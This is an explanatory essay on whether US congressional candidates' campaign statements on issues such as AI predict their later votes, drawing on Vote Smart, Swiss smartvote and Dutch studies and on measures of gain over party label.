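# Do Candidates' Stated Positions on Emerging Technology Predict Their Votes in Congress?

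## What candidates say, what Congress votes on, and what it means to predict

Candidates for the United States Congress usually tell voters where they stand on at least some issues, and the winners then vote on legislation for two years in the House of Representatives or six in the Senate. For decades, political scientists have compared these statements with the votes, mostly on long-running issues such as abortion, taxes and defense. The comparison is harder for emerging technologies because the parties may not yet have a position on them, and a candidate may be taking a position on a bill that nobody has written.

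Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, with ten House races and one Senate race still open. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses from AI, utility bills that voters blame on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The winners take their seats in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Anyone trying to forecast how most of the newcomers will vote has little to go on besides their party and what they said while campaigning.

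### Kinds of campaign statement

Campaign statements differ in how precise they are and in the consequences of breaking them. A statement is precise if a reader could tell which vote on a particular bill would contradict it. The consequences depend on who would notice the contradiction and what they could do about it.

A candidate questionnaire is a list of policy questions that a nonprofit, newspaper or interest group sends to candidates before an election. The sender publishes the answers or uses them to decide whom to support. Every candidate sees the same wording, so the answers are easy to compare across districts, but their precision depends on who drafted the questions. When the sender has money to give, candidates also have a reason to choose the answer that will attract it. Axios reported in *AI+ Government* that one AI safeguards group with ties to several super PACs (political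 committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) has called on candidates to make their AI positions clear, with millions of dollars at stake.

A pledge is a fixed text that a candidate signs, promising a specific action in office. The most familiar one comes from Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group that has collected signatures since the 1980s on a promise to oppose income tax increases. Because the signer cannot soften the wording and the group has a strong incentive to publicize a breach, a pledge is probably the most politically damaging kind of statement to break.

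Website text is at the other end. The candidate picks the subject and the wording and can delete the page after the election. Good Morning America (2026) found that three candidates who had won their March primaries had similar lines on their websites saying that China must not overtake the United States in the AI race. A member could probably support almost any AI bill, for regulation or against it, and still be consistent with that position.

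Television ads are short, and outside groups pay for many of them. In 2026 the super PACs of two rival AI groups, Leading the Future and Public First, put over $50 million into almost 50 races, but their television and online ads mostly didn't mention AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Such ads are evidence of whom a group wants in Congress, but they give a forecaster almost no information about what the candidate has promised.

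Interviews and press question-and-answer features vary with the reporter. The Texas Tribune (2026) asked the Democrats running for Senate in Texas about a proposal, backed by Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans, to bar states from regulating AI. That is close to the wording of a real bill. But Congress could combine preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, with new federal safety duties, and an opponent of preemption might then vote either way in good faith. Some candidates volunteer more than reporters ask for. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, Curi reports, and a later vote against either would plainly be a reversal.

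### The Vote Smart questionnaire

Much of the academic evidence on whether winners vote as they said they would comes from a single questionnaire. Project Vote Smart, a nonpartisan nonprofit, has surveyed candidates before every election since 1992. Older studies call the survey the National Political Awareness Test, or NPAT; the organization now calls it the Political Courage Test. According to *About the Political Courage Test*, Vote Smart sends the survey to candidates for president, Congress, governor and state legislatures. It draws the issues from polls, party platforms, major speeches and legislative agendas, and aims for subjects likely to come up in the next session.

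The older version of Vote Smart's candidate questionnaire offered lists of principles to tick. One edition's education section had 13, from merit pay for teachers to abstinence-only education, and let candidates write in their own, according to the River Cities' Reader, a Quad Cities newspaper. Vote Smart's *Political Courage Test* (2024) consists mostly of yes-or-no questions. Its only technology question is whether the candidate generally supports more regulation of social media companies, and it has no questions on AI. A yes to the social media question could mean support for child-safety rules, for privacy limits, or for stopping platforms from removing political posts, so members who gave the same answer could vote differently on a bill.

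Fewer candidates answer at all than in the 1990s. The River Cities' Reader reported response rates of 63 percent in 1994, 72 percent in 1996, 63 percent in 1998 and 60 percent in 2000. Vote Smart's *Candidates Flunk 20-Year Study of Political Courage* (2012) gives 38 percent of congressional candidates for 2010 and 23 percent for 2012. The rate then stayed near that level, at 26 percent in Vote Smart's *2018 National Political Courage Test Results* (2018) and 24 percent in its *76% of Congressional Candidates Flunk Courage Test* (2020), even though staff and volunteers contacted candidates up to 14 times over ten months.

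The few candidates who answer are also unrepresentative of those who end up voting in Congress. In Vote Smart's *2016 Congressional Political Courage Test Results* (2016), 293 of 1,200 candidates returned the questionnaire, and 115 of those were independents or members of minor parties, who rarely win. Only 32 of 416 sitting members of Congress answered, or about 8 percent, compared with a third of challengers. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who answer, or those who win, differ from the rest. A study of the 1996 candidates could draw on most of the field, but a study of the 2016 candidates would have had to generalize from about a quarter of it, including very few incumbents.

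Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American politics, has the same problem as Vote Smart. In 2024, 19.2 percent of the 28,246 candidates in its core coverage answered its survey, the highest rate since the survey began in 2018. Only about a fifth of the respondents whose races it tracked won.

The excuse Vote Smart hears most often from candidates who don't respond is that opponents will use their answers in attack ads. McDivitt (2011), in *Candidates Running in 2011 Lack Courage*, adds that party leaders and consultants on both sides advise against responding, partly because it gives a campaign less control over its message. Publishing an answer therefore carries some risk, which strengthens the answer as evidence. But candidates may also be most likely to hold back where a clear answer would hurt them.

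When a candidate refuses to answer, Vote Smart infers a likely position from the public record, including past votes, and publishes that. These positions can distort a test of prediction, because a position inferred from a member's old votes will tend to agree with the member's new ones. Vote Smart also lets candidates change their answers at any time, so a fair test needs the answers as they stood before the election.

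### How a bill reaches a recorded vote

A bill begins when a member introduces it. In the House, that member is the sponsor, and others may formally add their names as cosponsors (Congressional Research Service, *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills*, 2025). The House normally refers the bill to a committee the same day, and most bills go no further. If the committee takes one up, its members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A committee vote can show where members stand, but only for the few dozen who serve on the committee.

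House members usually vote first on a "rule," a resolution that sets the terms of debate. Members tend to side with their party on this procedural vote even when they dislike the bill. Votes on amendments may follow, and then the vote on final passage. Each of these can be a roll-call vote, in which the clerk records each member's yes or no by name. Each kind of vote measures something different. For example, a member who promised to support AI testing requirements might vote for an amendment that adds them and against the bill that contains them, and could defend both votes.

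Any senator can prolong debate on a bill, and ending debate on most legislation, a step called cloture, takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Certain budget bills are exempt. The cloture vote is formally procedural, but it often decides a bill's fate, and a senator who opposes cloture on a bill he or she promised to support has in practice helped to block it. With 55 or 56 seats, Democrats will need at least four or five Republican votes for cloture.

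Both chambers must then pass the same text and send it to the president. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump keeps the veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A frontier AI bill sets duties such as testing, reporting or licensing for the developers of the most capable models. If Trump vetoed one, supporters would need around 30 House Republicans and a dozen Republican senators to override him, by WilmerHale's count. Those Republicans' campaign statements may therefore matter more to a forecast than Democrats' statements.

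Two procedures can force a vote that the leadership or a committee would rather avoid. A discharge petition brings a bill to the House floor once 218 members sign it. The House publishes the signatures, so signing is also on the record, and it sometimes takes more courage than the vote that follows. A Congressional Review Act resolution cancels a recent agency rule. Opponents cannot filibuster it in the Senate, so a simple majority is enough, though the president can still veto it. The law fixes the resolution's wording, so members cannot amend it, and the vote gives researchers about as clear evidence of a member's position on the rule as any vote can. Resolutions on net neutrality (rules against internet providers favoring some traffic over other traffic) and broadband privacy have both come to the floor this way.

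Most bills never get a roll call. Members introduce well over ten thousand in each two-year Congress, and only a few hundred become law. Many of those pass by voice vote, where the presiding officer judges the result by ear, or by unanimous consent, where nobody objects. Contested bills would best test a campaign promise, but leaders can keep them off the floor. Roll calls therefore lean toward measures that the majority's leaders wanted to vote on.

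Cosponsorship fills part of the gap, since members can cosponsor a bill that never moves. The Congressional Research Service notes that others generally read it as a sign of support. In the House, it can occasionally lead to a vote. A bill that a committee has not reported, but that holds 290 cosponsors for 25 legislative days, can go on a "Consensus Calendar," from which the Speaker must schedule at least one measure in most weeks when the House meets. But cosponsoring a bill commits a member to less than voting for it, because a cosponsor can withdraw until the last committee has reported the bill, and the text may change considerably before a vote.

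### Three questions that often get mixed up

Keeping one's word can mean several things for a candidate. The simplest is that their votes in Congress match the positions they stated before the election. The usual measure is the consistency rate, the share of votes that match.

A high consistency rate does not show that candidates' statements help forecast their votes, because party label alone may predict those votes almost as well. Suppose 100 winners take a position on a bill and 90 then vote accordingly, but a guess from party label would have been right for 88 of the 100 votes. The relevant measure for forecasting is the gain over party, roughly the share of the party guess's errors that the statements remove.

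Political scientists do draw this distinction. The abstract of a research grant, which Grantome reposts, asks separately how often pre-election positions agree with later choices and how useful the positions are for predicting them. The researchers planned to take positions from the NPAT and from campaign websites, match them to roll-call votes on directly related bills, and count the matches. They would then put the positions into standard statistical models of voting, to see whether they still carried information alongside everything else. The abstract describes this link between winners' positions and their votes as the least studied of four conditions for elections to shape policy. (The others are that candidates differ, that voters notice, and that they vote on the difference.)

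That design takes policy choices from roll calls, so it can't capture positions on which Congress never voted. Whether a vote took place is a separate question, and for new technology it may be the most important one. In February, Axios noted that Congress had passed no major AI legislation (*Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns*, 2026). In June, Michigan Public described bipartisan agreement that Congress should set more rules for AI, alongside federal bills that had stalled (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). A member who promised such rules and never got to vote on them has not broken the promise, but a forecaster who read it as a sign of coming legislation would still have been wrong.

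### Three views

*Promises to Keep?* (2012), the opening chapter of a book on congressional campaigns, describes a prevailing belief that campaigns have little issue content and put little pressure on winners to follow through. Researchers mostly debate narrower claims.

One view is that winning candidates mostly vote as they said they would, so a clear statement can be taken nearly at face value. A second is that consistency rates are high but don't help with prediction, because party label already predicts the vote and the statement mostly repeats it. Both views can be true of the same roll call. A third view, specific to subjects like AI, is that positions on new technology are too unsettled to rely on, because candidates take them before the parties have chosen sides and before anyone knows what the bill will contain. If so, even strong evidence from abortion or tax votes may not apply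 to these subjects.

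## The case that winners mostly vote as they said they would

To check whether winners vote as they said they would, researchers need a written position from before the election and a recorded vote on roughly the same question. Studies of Congress have often taken the written position from Vote Smart's candidate questionnaire. The most direct test uses answers from 1996, when most candidates still returned it.

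### Votes on the environment

Ringquist and Dasse (2004), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises?*, compared the 1996 questionnaire answers with roll-call votes on environmental issues in the 105th Congress (1997–1998). Members voted consistently with their answers 73 percent of the time. Random voting would have matched about half the time, so the answers clearly helped predict votes.

The researchers also found that the answers helped to predict votes after controlling for party, race, gender, campaign contributions and the member's previous environmental voting record. Controlling for previous votes makes this a fairly hard test, because a returning member's past votes on a subject are normally an excellent guide to future ones. The answers therefore probably contain information that neither the party label nor the voting record does. The improvement could still be small, because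 a predictor can pass this kind of test while correcting only a few wrong guesses.

Ringquist and Dasse also allowed for the possibility that candidates who returned the questionnaire differed from those who didn't. They used a bivariate probit model with selection, which jointly estimates which cases enter the data and how they turn out. This works if the model includes whatever made the respondents different.

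### What ads predict

Far more candidates advertise than answer Vote Smart's questions. Tracy Sulkin, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, had the storyboards of all the political ads that ran in the 75 largest media markets in 1998 and 2000 and the 100 largest in 2002. According to the university's *News flash*, her team coded what the ads of 391 House winners and 84 Senate winners said on 18 issues. The team then coded the bills each winner introduced or cosponsored in the next term the same way. On 14 of the 18 issues, winners who had talked about the issue were significantly more active on it than winners who hadn't, even in her strictest model.

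This measures activity on an issue, not the direction of a vote. By this standard, a candidate who ran ads about education kept the promise by cosponsoring either a bill for school vouchers or a bill to end them. Sulkin chose the measure because few bills reach a vote, most members have little control over the text of those that do, and she wanted to avoid judging whether a given vote was good or bad for education. Those are good reasons in a study of whether campaigns shape members' priorities. Her result may help a forecaster predict who will work on a subject, but it is little help in predicting who will vote yes, and even a cosponsor can vote no on the final bill.

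Some of her other findings are useful with that limit in mind. Winners who made vague appeals were just as active afterwards as winners with detailed plans. Sulkin explained in an interview with the University of Illinois that candidates get specific when the race is close, so a detailed plan is not a sign of greater interest. Candidates whose ads only attacked an opponent on an issue were no more active on it than candidates who never raised it. Peterson (2008) reports in *Promises, Promises* that senators who mentioned an issue in just one ad were less likely to follow up than those who featured it, but that prominence made little difference for House members. Senate candidates typically covered seven or eight issues and House candidates four or five.

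Precision still matters, because although vague and specific ads predict *activity* equally well, only a statement with some content can predict a yes or no vote. Talking a lot about a subject may not predict votes. *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators* (Wynes, Dickau and colleagues, 2023) found no link between how often members tweeted about climate in the six months before the 2020 election and how they voted on it.

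Both American studies mix newcomers with members seeking reelection, whose campaign statements partly report what they have already done. Dobson, Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Outcome-Consequential Campaigning*, avoided this problem by looking only at first successful campaigns. For all 814 people who served in the House between 2011 and 2021, they searched press coverage of the first win, 38,319 documents in total, for signs that the candidate had promised to work with the other party. Those who had made that promise produced about 25 percent more laws in their first three terms than the rest. This result again concerns conduct in general, not votes on particular questions, but it suggests that what newcomers say before they have any record in Congress is more than posturing.

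### Individual candidates in Switzerland

The most detailed comparison of individual candidates' answers with their votes comes from Switzerland. Before each national election, a website called smartvote invites every candidate to fill in the same questionnaire, which had 70 questions in 2003 and 73 in 2007. Voters can fill it in too and see which candidates agree with them. Political scientists call this kind of website a voting advice application. In 2011, 85 percent of about 3,500 candidates answered. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009) report in *The Strength of Promissory Representation* that 69.5 percent of the candidates who won seats in 2003 had answered, as had 93.5 percent of those who won in 2007. Because so many winners answered, the selection effect is much less of a worry than it is with Vote Smart's answers.

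Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz (2014), in *Keeping Promises*, found 34 smartvote questions that later came to a vote in identical or nearly identical form in the National Council, the 200-seat lower house. Matching 254 members' answers to their votes produced 4,800 pairs. They counted any agreement, full or weak, as a promise to vote yes and any disagreement as a promise to vote no, and dropped abstentions and absences. The votes matched the answers in 86.3 percent of the pairs.

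Switzerland is a better comparison for the United States than most European countries. Voters can pick individual candidates from different parties, regional party branches choose who runs, and national leaders have few ways to punish members who rebel. The government also doesn't fall if it loses a vote, so members are freer to vote as they like. Using the same 34 items, Schwarz and colleagues judged that Swiss members vote as they said they would at a considerably higher rate than American members.

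But consistency varied by party. Social Democrats and Greens voted in line with their answers more than 93 percent of the time, members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party 86.6 percent, Liberals 80.3 percent and Christian Democrats 75.8 percent. Liberals and Christian Democrats are the center parties, which usually decide whether a majority forms on the left or the right, and members who have to strike deals will more often vote for something other than what they first wanted.

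How firmly a candidate answered also made a large difference. The questionnaire offered four answers. The results below come from the counts in the chapter's appendix, which cover 4,738 of the pairs.

| Answer before the election | Pairs | Votes that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agree | 1,864 | 91% |
| Weakly agree | 620 | 64% |
| Weakly disagree | 483 | 70% |
| Fully disagree | 1,771 | 93% |

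Overall, firm answers matched members' votes 92 percent of the time and weak ones 66 percent. Some of this gap reflects other differences between the members and the issues. After Fivaz and colleagues controlled for those, a firm answer still multiplied the odds of a matching vote by about 3.5.

### Disagreeing with one's own party

By far the strongest predictor of a changed position was disagreement with the member's own party group, meaning that the member's answer conflicted with the position most of the group took. Fivaz and colleagues write that this makes the odds of a change about 500 times higher. Their own coefficient implies a much smaller number, and the size of this effect matters a good deal for forecasting.

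The chapter uses a logistic regression. Such a model predicts the logarithm of the odds that a vote matches the answer, where the odds are the chance that it matches divided by the chance that it doesn't. To turn a coefficient into a multiplier for the odds, one raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient. The coefficient for disagreement with the party group is −3.98, so the odds of a matching vote shrink by a factor of

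e^3.98 ≈ 54.

A factor of 500 would need a coefficient of about −6.2, so the figure in the text looks like an error. The 2009 working paper supports the smaller number, since Schwarz and colleagues obtained a coefficient of −3.69 there from nearly the same data and correctly described it as a factor of 40 (e^3.69 ≈ 40).

Even a factor of 54 sounds larger than it is, because it applies to odds, not probabilities. Suppose a member whose group agrees with him has a 95 percent chance of voting as he said, or odds of 19 to 1. If the group disagrees instead, dividing those odds by 54 gives about 0.35 to 1, a 26 percent chance. Dividing them by 500 would give a chance under 4 percent. The raw counts in the working paper fit the first calculation much better. Members whose answers had contradicted their group's position still voted as they had said roughly a third of the time. Members whose answers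 had matched it hardly ever switched.

The 86.3 percent average combines two very different results. A Swiss candidate's answer was an excellent guide to the vote when the party group held the same position, but it was usually wrong when the group did not. This weakens the case for taking a clear statement nearly at face value, because a forecaster learns something new only from the candidates who disagree with their party. Still, a forecaster who assumed that every Swiss member would follow the group would have been wrong about a third of the dissenters.

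Schwarz and colleagues suggest several reasons why dissenters end up voting with their party. Fellow legislators may persuade or press them. They may not have cared much about the issue, which is probably more common in the center parties. Or they may have adjusted their questionnaire answers to please voters. Some Swiss parties give candidates guidelines for filling in the questionnaire, though in one survey only 10 percent of candidates said they had followed them to a considerable extent, and another 45 percent said they had done so on a few questions.

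It is less clear whether newcomers change their minds more than incumbents do. *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2010) lists being in a first term among the factors that make a change more likely. In the 2014 chapter, which uses a somewhat different model, incumbents' advantage in consistency is smaller and could easily be due to chance.

The Swiss studies also cover only questions that parliament took up. The researchers could match 34 of the 143 questions in the two questionnaires, or about a quarter.

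More recent data seem to point the same way. Smartvote (2026) compared answers to its questionnaire with parliamentary votes from 2019 to 2023 and reports that they mostly matched, more often than people tend to assume. This is weaker evidence than the independent studies because Smartvote has an interest in showing that its questionnaire is worth reading, and it describes the match as "mostly" rather than giving a percentage.

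### Parties in and out of government

Fivaz and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the Netherlands and found much less agreement. Dutch voting advice applications ask parties, not candidates, for their positions, and the Dutch parliament mostly votes by show of hands and records the vote by party. The study compared as many as 49 statements per party from the 2006 election with later votes, for a total of 433 pairs. Governing parties voted in line with their answers 51.0 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and opposition parties did so 81.6 percent of the time.

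The researchers think the main reason is that governing parties reject opposition proposals even when they agree with the general message. The Christian Democrats, who led the government, had said before the election that they favored extending nuclear energy. In parliament they voted against motions from the right for more nuclear power and motions from the left for a moratorium on new plants. They apparently preferred to leave the matter to the cabinet.

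The Dutch figure for governing parties probably overstates the problem for Congress, because American parties have no coalition agreements to protect and a member can defy the president without bringing down the government. But something similar happens in the House, where members of the majority often vote down an amendment because of who proposed it. A member who promised to support a policy and then opposes the minority's version of it will look inconsistent in the data, and a forecast based on the promise would be wrong, whatever the member's real view of the policy.

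In the Dutch data, parties were also more likely to vote consistently when the question closely matched the bill. The researchers rated each match on a scale that ran in practice from 50, for an adequate match on a somewhat different issue, to 100, for a near-perfect one. The effect of match quality adds up over the length of the scale, though the researchers describe it as small. In the models that use both of the Dutch voting advice applications, the coefficient is 0.02 or 0.03 per point, so going from a match rated 60 to one rated 90 multiplies the odds of a consistent vote by roughly 1.8 to 2.5. In a model limited to one of the applications, the coefficient is 0.05 and the odds multiply by about 4.5. Fivaz and colleagues reasonably conclude that votes become harder to predict when the proposals before parliament differ a lot from those that parties discussed in the campaign. This is a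 serious problem for any subject on which the bills don't exist yet.

### Why pledge fulfilment by governments is a different question

Defenders of politicians often cite a larger body of research on whether parties keep their election pledges. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States. In a 2016 manuscript of the study, which covers slightly fewer pledges, parties that went on to govern at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of theirs (5,044 of 8,547). British governments, all single-party majorities in the period studied, at least partly fulfilled 86 percent.

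These numbers measure whether government policy changed as a party's program promised, which the researchers checked in laws, decrees and budgets. They aren't directly comparable to the 73 percent in Congress or the 86.3 percent in Switzerland, because they don't measure how individual members voted. Republican platforms, for example, have regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion. Every Republican in Congress could vote for one and the pledge would still go unfulfilled, because an amendment needs far larger majorities than the party has had. A promised policy can also pass even though some of the party's own members oppose it.

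Whether parties fulfil their pledges also depends on circumstances that have little to do with sincerity. Single-party governments keep more pledges than coalitions do. *Promises made, promises kept* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) reports that governing parties also fulfil a smaller share of their pledges the more economically globalized their country is, partly because trade agreements and mobile investors limit what they can do. A low fulfilment rate is therefore possible even if every legislator voted as promised. The cross-national research is good evidence that parties don't write programs and then forget them, but it is of very little use for forecasting an individual member's vote.

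### Why winners might keep their word

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for this consistency, with different implications for forecasting. One is that candidates mostly say what they think, voters choose someone whose views they like, and the winner acts on those views. On this account, a campaign statement helps predict votes because it reveals a conviction, and it would do so equally well if nobody checked whether the member kept to it. The other is that members fear losing their seats if they break their word. In that case, making the statement constrains how they vote, and more visible statements should constrain them more.

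Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, offers good evidence on what drives individual votes, though it comes from state legislatures and doesn't involve campaign promises directly. In 23 states, citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting signatures. This let Matsusaka compare legislators' votes on a law with their own districts' votes on the same law, using 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in 10 states.

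Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time. That rose to 92.9 percent when their ideology and their district's opinion agreed, and fell to 27.9 percent when the two conflicted. In cases of conflict, then, legislators followed their ideology 72 percent of the time. Misreading the voters doesn't fully explain this, as an Alaskan law on aerial wolf hunting shows. Less than four years after Alaskans banned this kind of hunting by ballot initiative, the legislature overrode the ban by 14 votes to 5 in one chamber and 27 to 11 in the other. Voters then threw out the new law.

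Matsusaka found little evidence that fear of defeat was behind most votes. Legislators in close districts were not meaningfully more likely to follow their voters than those in safe ones. Legislators whom term limits barred from running again sided with their district 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points less often, depending on the model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. District opinion did have some influence. For a legislator whose ideology was against a law, an increase in the district's support from 40 to 60 percent raised the estimated chance of a yes vote from 20 to 50 percent. But switching the legislator's ideology from opposed to in favor had a bigger effect at every level of public support.

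This favors the first explanation. However, Matsusaka measured ideology with scores derived from legislators' past votes, so to some extent he was using votes to explain votes. He argues that the scores still capture something like conviction, because they change little over a career or when a legislator's constituency changes. He also notes that dividing legislators into conservatives and progressives produces essentially the same groups as dividing them by party, and that his results hold if he uses party instead. His evidence that legislators vote their convictions is therefore equally good evidence that they vote with their party.

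Fear of punishment may still matter. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki (2022), in *Congressional Representation*, linked House members' votes on 44 bills from 2006 to 2018 with what their constituents believed about those votes. Constituents who thought they agreed with their representative on the issues were much more likely to approve of the representative. But most districts have people on both sides of most issues, so the effect on the overall result was far smaller. Breaking a promise may be slightly riskier than departing from a general stance. Dobson and colleagues cite research by Tabitha Bonilla, a political scientist at Northwestern University, who found that voters distinguish a general stance from a promise to vote a specific way, and judge candidates more harshly for breaking a promise.

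The Swiss data contain a more direct clue that some members may be more likely to vote as they said they would when others can see their votes. During the period that Schwarz and colleagues studied, the National Council recorded all votes electronically but published only about a third of them by name. The odds that members voted as they had said were about 1.6 times higher when the vote was public. Some of this difference could be an artifact, since any 30 members could demand publication and would presumably do so on votes where they looked good.

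In Sulkin's ad study, relatively safe members followed through more than those in danger of losing, though a small group who ran with little or no opposition followed through less. She argues that keeping promises helps make a seat safe, since members who followed through did better at the next election. If she is right, a forecaster shouldn't discount a statement merely because the candidate represents a safe district.

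Both explanations are probably true for some members. Conviction probably accounts for most consistent votes, because most votes attract too little attention for anyone to be afraid. Fear should matter more for signed pledges and for the few roll calls that make the news.

### Promises to act and promises to refuse

The most serious counter-evidence from Congress comes from one of the researchers who produced the 73 percent figure. In 2004, Ringquist and Dasse concluded that candidates "routinely act to keep" their environmental promises. *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* (Ringquist, Neshkova and Aamidor, 2013) concludes instead that legislators "routinely defect" from them. It also finds that legislators were much more likely to abandon pro-environmental promises than others, which pushes policy toward weaker protection.

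The two conclusions are closer than they sound. Ringquist and colleagues summarize their result without giving a rate, and a 73 percent consistency rate implies that members broke 27 percent of their promises. The 73 percent will impress readers who expect politicians to lie, but those who want to know why the public's preference for strong environmental protection produces weak laws, which was the question in 2013, will be more struck by the 27 percent, particularly if most of the broken promises go in one direction.

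An overall rate can hide a large difference between kinds of promises. In an invented example, members make 100 promises about environmental votes, 60 for protection and 40 against, and break 22 of the first group and 5 of the second. They keep 73 percent of their promises overall, but only 63 percent of those for protection and almost 88 percent of those against.

The 2013 study also found that partisanship, constituency influence, majority party influence and the likely consequences for policy all affected defection. The last factor matters for forecasting because a member's chance of keeping a promise may depend on whether the vote could change the law. An average over many roll calls, most of them not close, could then overestimate how often members keep their promises on the few close ones.

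The asymmetry may extend beyond environmental policy. In the Dutch counts, parties that had agreed with a statement voted for the matching proposal 66 percent of the time, while parties that had disagreed voted against it about 80 percent of the time. In the Swiss data, the gap between yes and no answers is small, at two points for firm answers and six for weak ones. In the cross-national research, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89 percent of their pledges to keep things as they were, but only 56 percent of their pledges to change something.

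The cross-national gap is the least surprising, since it is easier to leave a law alone than to pass one. The gap in votes may have a different explanation: a candidate who says yes to an idea has not yet seen the bill. The bill will have a cost, a sponsor who may belong to the other party, and clauses the candidate never considered, and any of these can be a reason to vote against it. A candidate who said no can usually vote against any version. If that is right, a forecaster should trust a promise to oppose new regulation more than an equally clear promise to support it.

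## The case that party label already predicts the vote

If party label already predicts the vote, reading candidates' websites is of little use, even if winners mostly do what they said they would. Consistency rates such as Ringquist and Dasse's 73 percent include every promise to vote the way nearly all of the party was going to vote anyway.

### Counting the guesses that statements correct

To compute the gain over party, one first guesses that every member will vote with the majority of his or her party and counts the wrong guesses. One then counts the errors in a second set of guesses, based on other information such as campaign statements:

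gain over party = (party errors − new errors) / party errors

Suppose all 435 House members vote on a bill, and predicting their votes from party gets 20 wrong. If a model that uses their campaign statements gets 17 wrong, it reduces errors by (20 − 17) / 20, or 15 percent. Accuracy rises only from 95.4 to 96.1 percent, but the error reduction and the rise in accuracy both describe the same net improvement of three votes.

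Candidates' statements can match their votes at a very high rate and still predict those votes no better than party label does. Suppose that before the election, all 435 members took the position that most of their party later voted for. If 413 then vote as they said and 22 don't, the consistency rate is 95 percent. Guessing each member's vote from party would get the same 22 wrong.

The statements in that example are useless because nobody disagreed with his or her party. Say instead that *d* winners disagree with their party on a bill and that *k* of them then vote as they said. A forecaster who believes every statement corrects *k* of the errors in the party guess, but also makes *d* − *k* new errors, one for each dissenter who falls into line. If everyone has taken a clear position, the gain is

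(2*k* − *d*) / party errors.

The 15 percent gain above could come from nine dissenters, six of whom voted as they had said they would ((12 − 9) / 20). If only three of the nine had done so, the gain would have been −15 percent. Using dissenters' statements improves the forecast only when more than half of them vote as they said. In Switzerland only about a third did, so relying on every answer would have produced worse predictions than assuming that members would vote with their group.

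A forecaster can give a dissenter's statement partial weight, though. If a third of dissenters vote as they said they would, the best single guess for each of them is still a vote with the party, and the gain is zero. But with nine dissenters, the party should lose about three votes, which matters to someone counting votes on a close bill or a veto override. The formula misses this value because it scores yes-or-no guesses one member at a time.

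### What six measures add to party

Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates’ Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, tested how much researchers can learn about a candidate, beyond party, from six measures that place candidates on a left-right scale. The measures are based on candidates' answers to Vote Smart's questionnaire, the votes some candidates had cast as state legislators, their donors, their Twitter followers, the perceptions of ordinary survey respondents, and the perceptions of "experts," who were state legislators and delegates to party conventions.

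All of these measures typically put over 95 percent of candidates in the right party, but they agree much less about who is moderate and who is extreme within a party. The average correlation between two measures was 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans, which means that on average each measure explained only 33 percent of the variation in another among Democrats and 18 percent among Republicans. For example, Dave Reichert, a Republican congressman, had one of the most liberal voting records in his party in 2010, while a measure based on his donors placed him in its conservative wing.

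Tausanovitch and Warshaw then compared the measures with House votes from 2001 to 2012. Part of the comparison used DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members on a left-right scale based on all their roll-call votes. For newcomers, they compared measures from before the first term with votes from afterwards. Within a party, none of the measures explained more than about a third of the variation in newcomers' later scores, and most explained much less.

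They also predicted individual roll calls. Their calculation uses the gain formula above, with errors added up over all votes before dividing. Twitter followers drop out because that measure existed for only one Congress. The results for the other five are:

| Measure from before the first term | New House members | Correct from party | Correct from the measure | Gain over party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
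| Questionnaire answers | 39 | 93.4% | 93.9% | 7.3% |
| State legislative votes | 110 | 93.6% | 94.2% | 9.4% |
| Donors | 330 | 92.4% | 92.7% | 3.5% |
| Expert ratings | 44 | 92.1% | 92.5% | 5.2% |
| Survey respondents' perceptions | 188 | 92.6% | 92.8% | 2.0% |

In a vote of the full House, a gain of 7.3 percent would mean about two more correct guesses, since party alone would miss roughly 29 members and the questionnaire scores about 27. That difference is negligible for most purposes, and even this estimate is shaky because it rests on 39 people, about an eighth of the 330 newcomers in the data. Shor and Rogowski (2016), in *Ideology and the Congressional Vote Appendix*, report lower response rates among winners, Republicans, well-funded candidates and strong challengers. The Senate had too few respondents to test the questionnaire scores. For 61 new senators, a measure based on donors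 produced a gain of 14.5 percent. The other two available measures did somewhat better, but on samples of 31 and eight, from which Tausanovitch and Warshaw decline to draw firm conclusions.

The questionnaire scores' gains over party look less weak when compared with the most a left-right scale could achieve. DW-NOMINATE scores, which are calculated from the votes themselves, had a gain over party of only 15 percent for all House members in the same period. The best possible left-right ordering of members would have produced a gain of 19.1 percent. The questionnaire scores therefore achieved perhaps half the gain possible with perfect knowledge of members' general ideology, although the samples differ and the comparison is rough.

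### Two limits of the test

The first reason for caution is that the test replaced party with a candidate's score instead of using both. A model with both might do slightly better than a model with only one.

More importantly, the score is a summary of all of a candidate's answers. The standard model of voting behind it assumes that a member votes yes when the bill is closer to his or her own position than the existing law is. If *x* is the member's position on the left-right line, *a* the position of existing law and *b* that of the bill, the member votes yes when

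(*x* − *a*)² − (*x* − *b*)² + a random term > 0.

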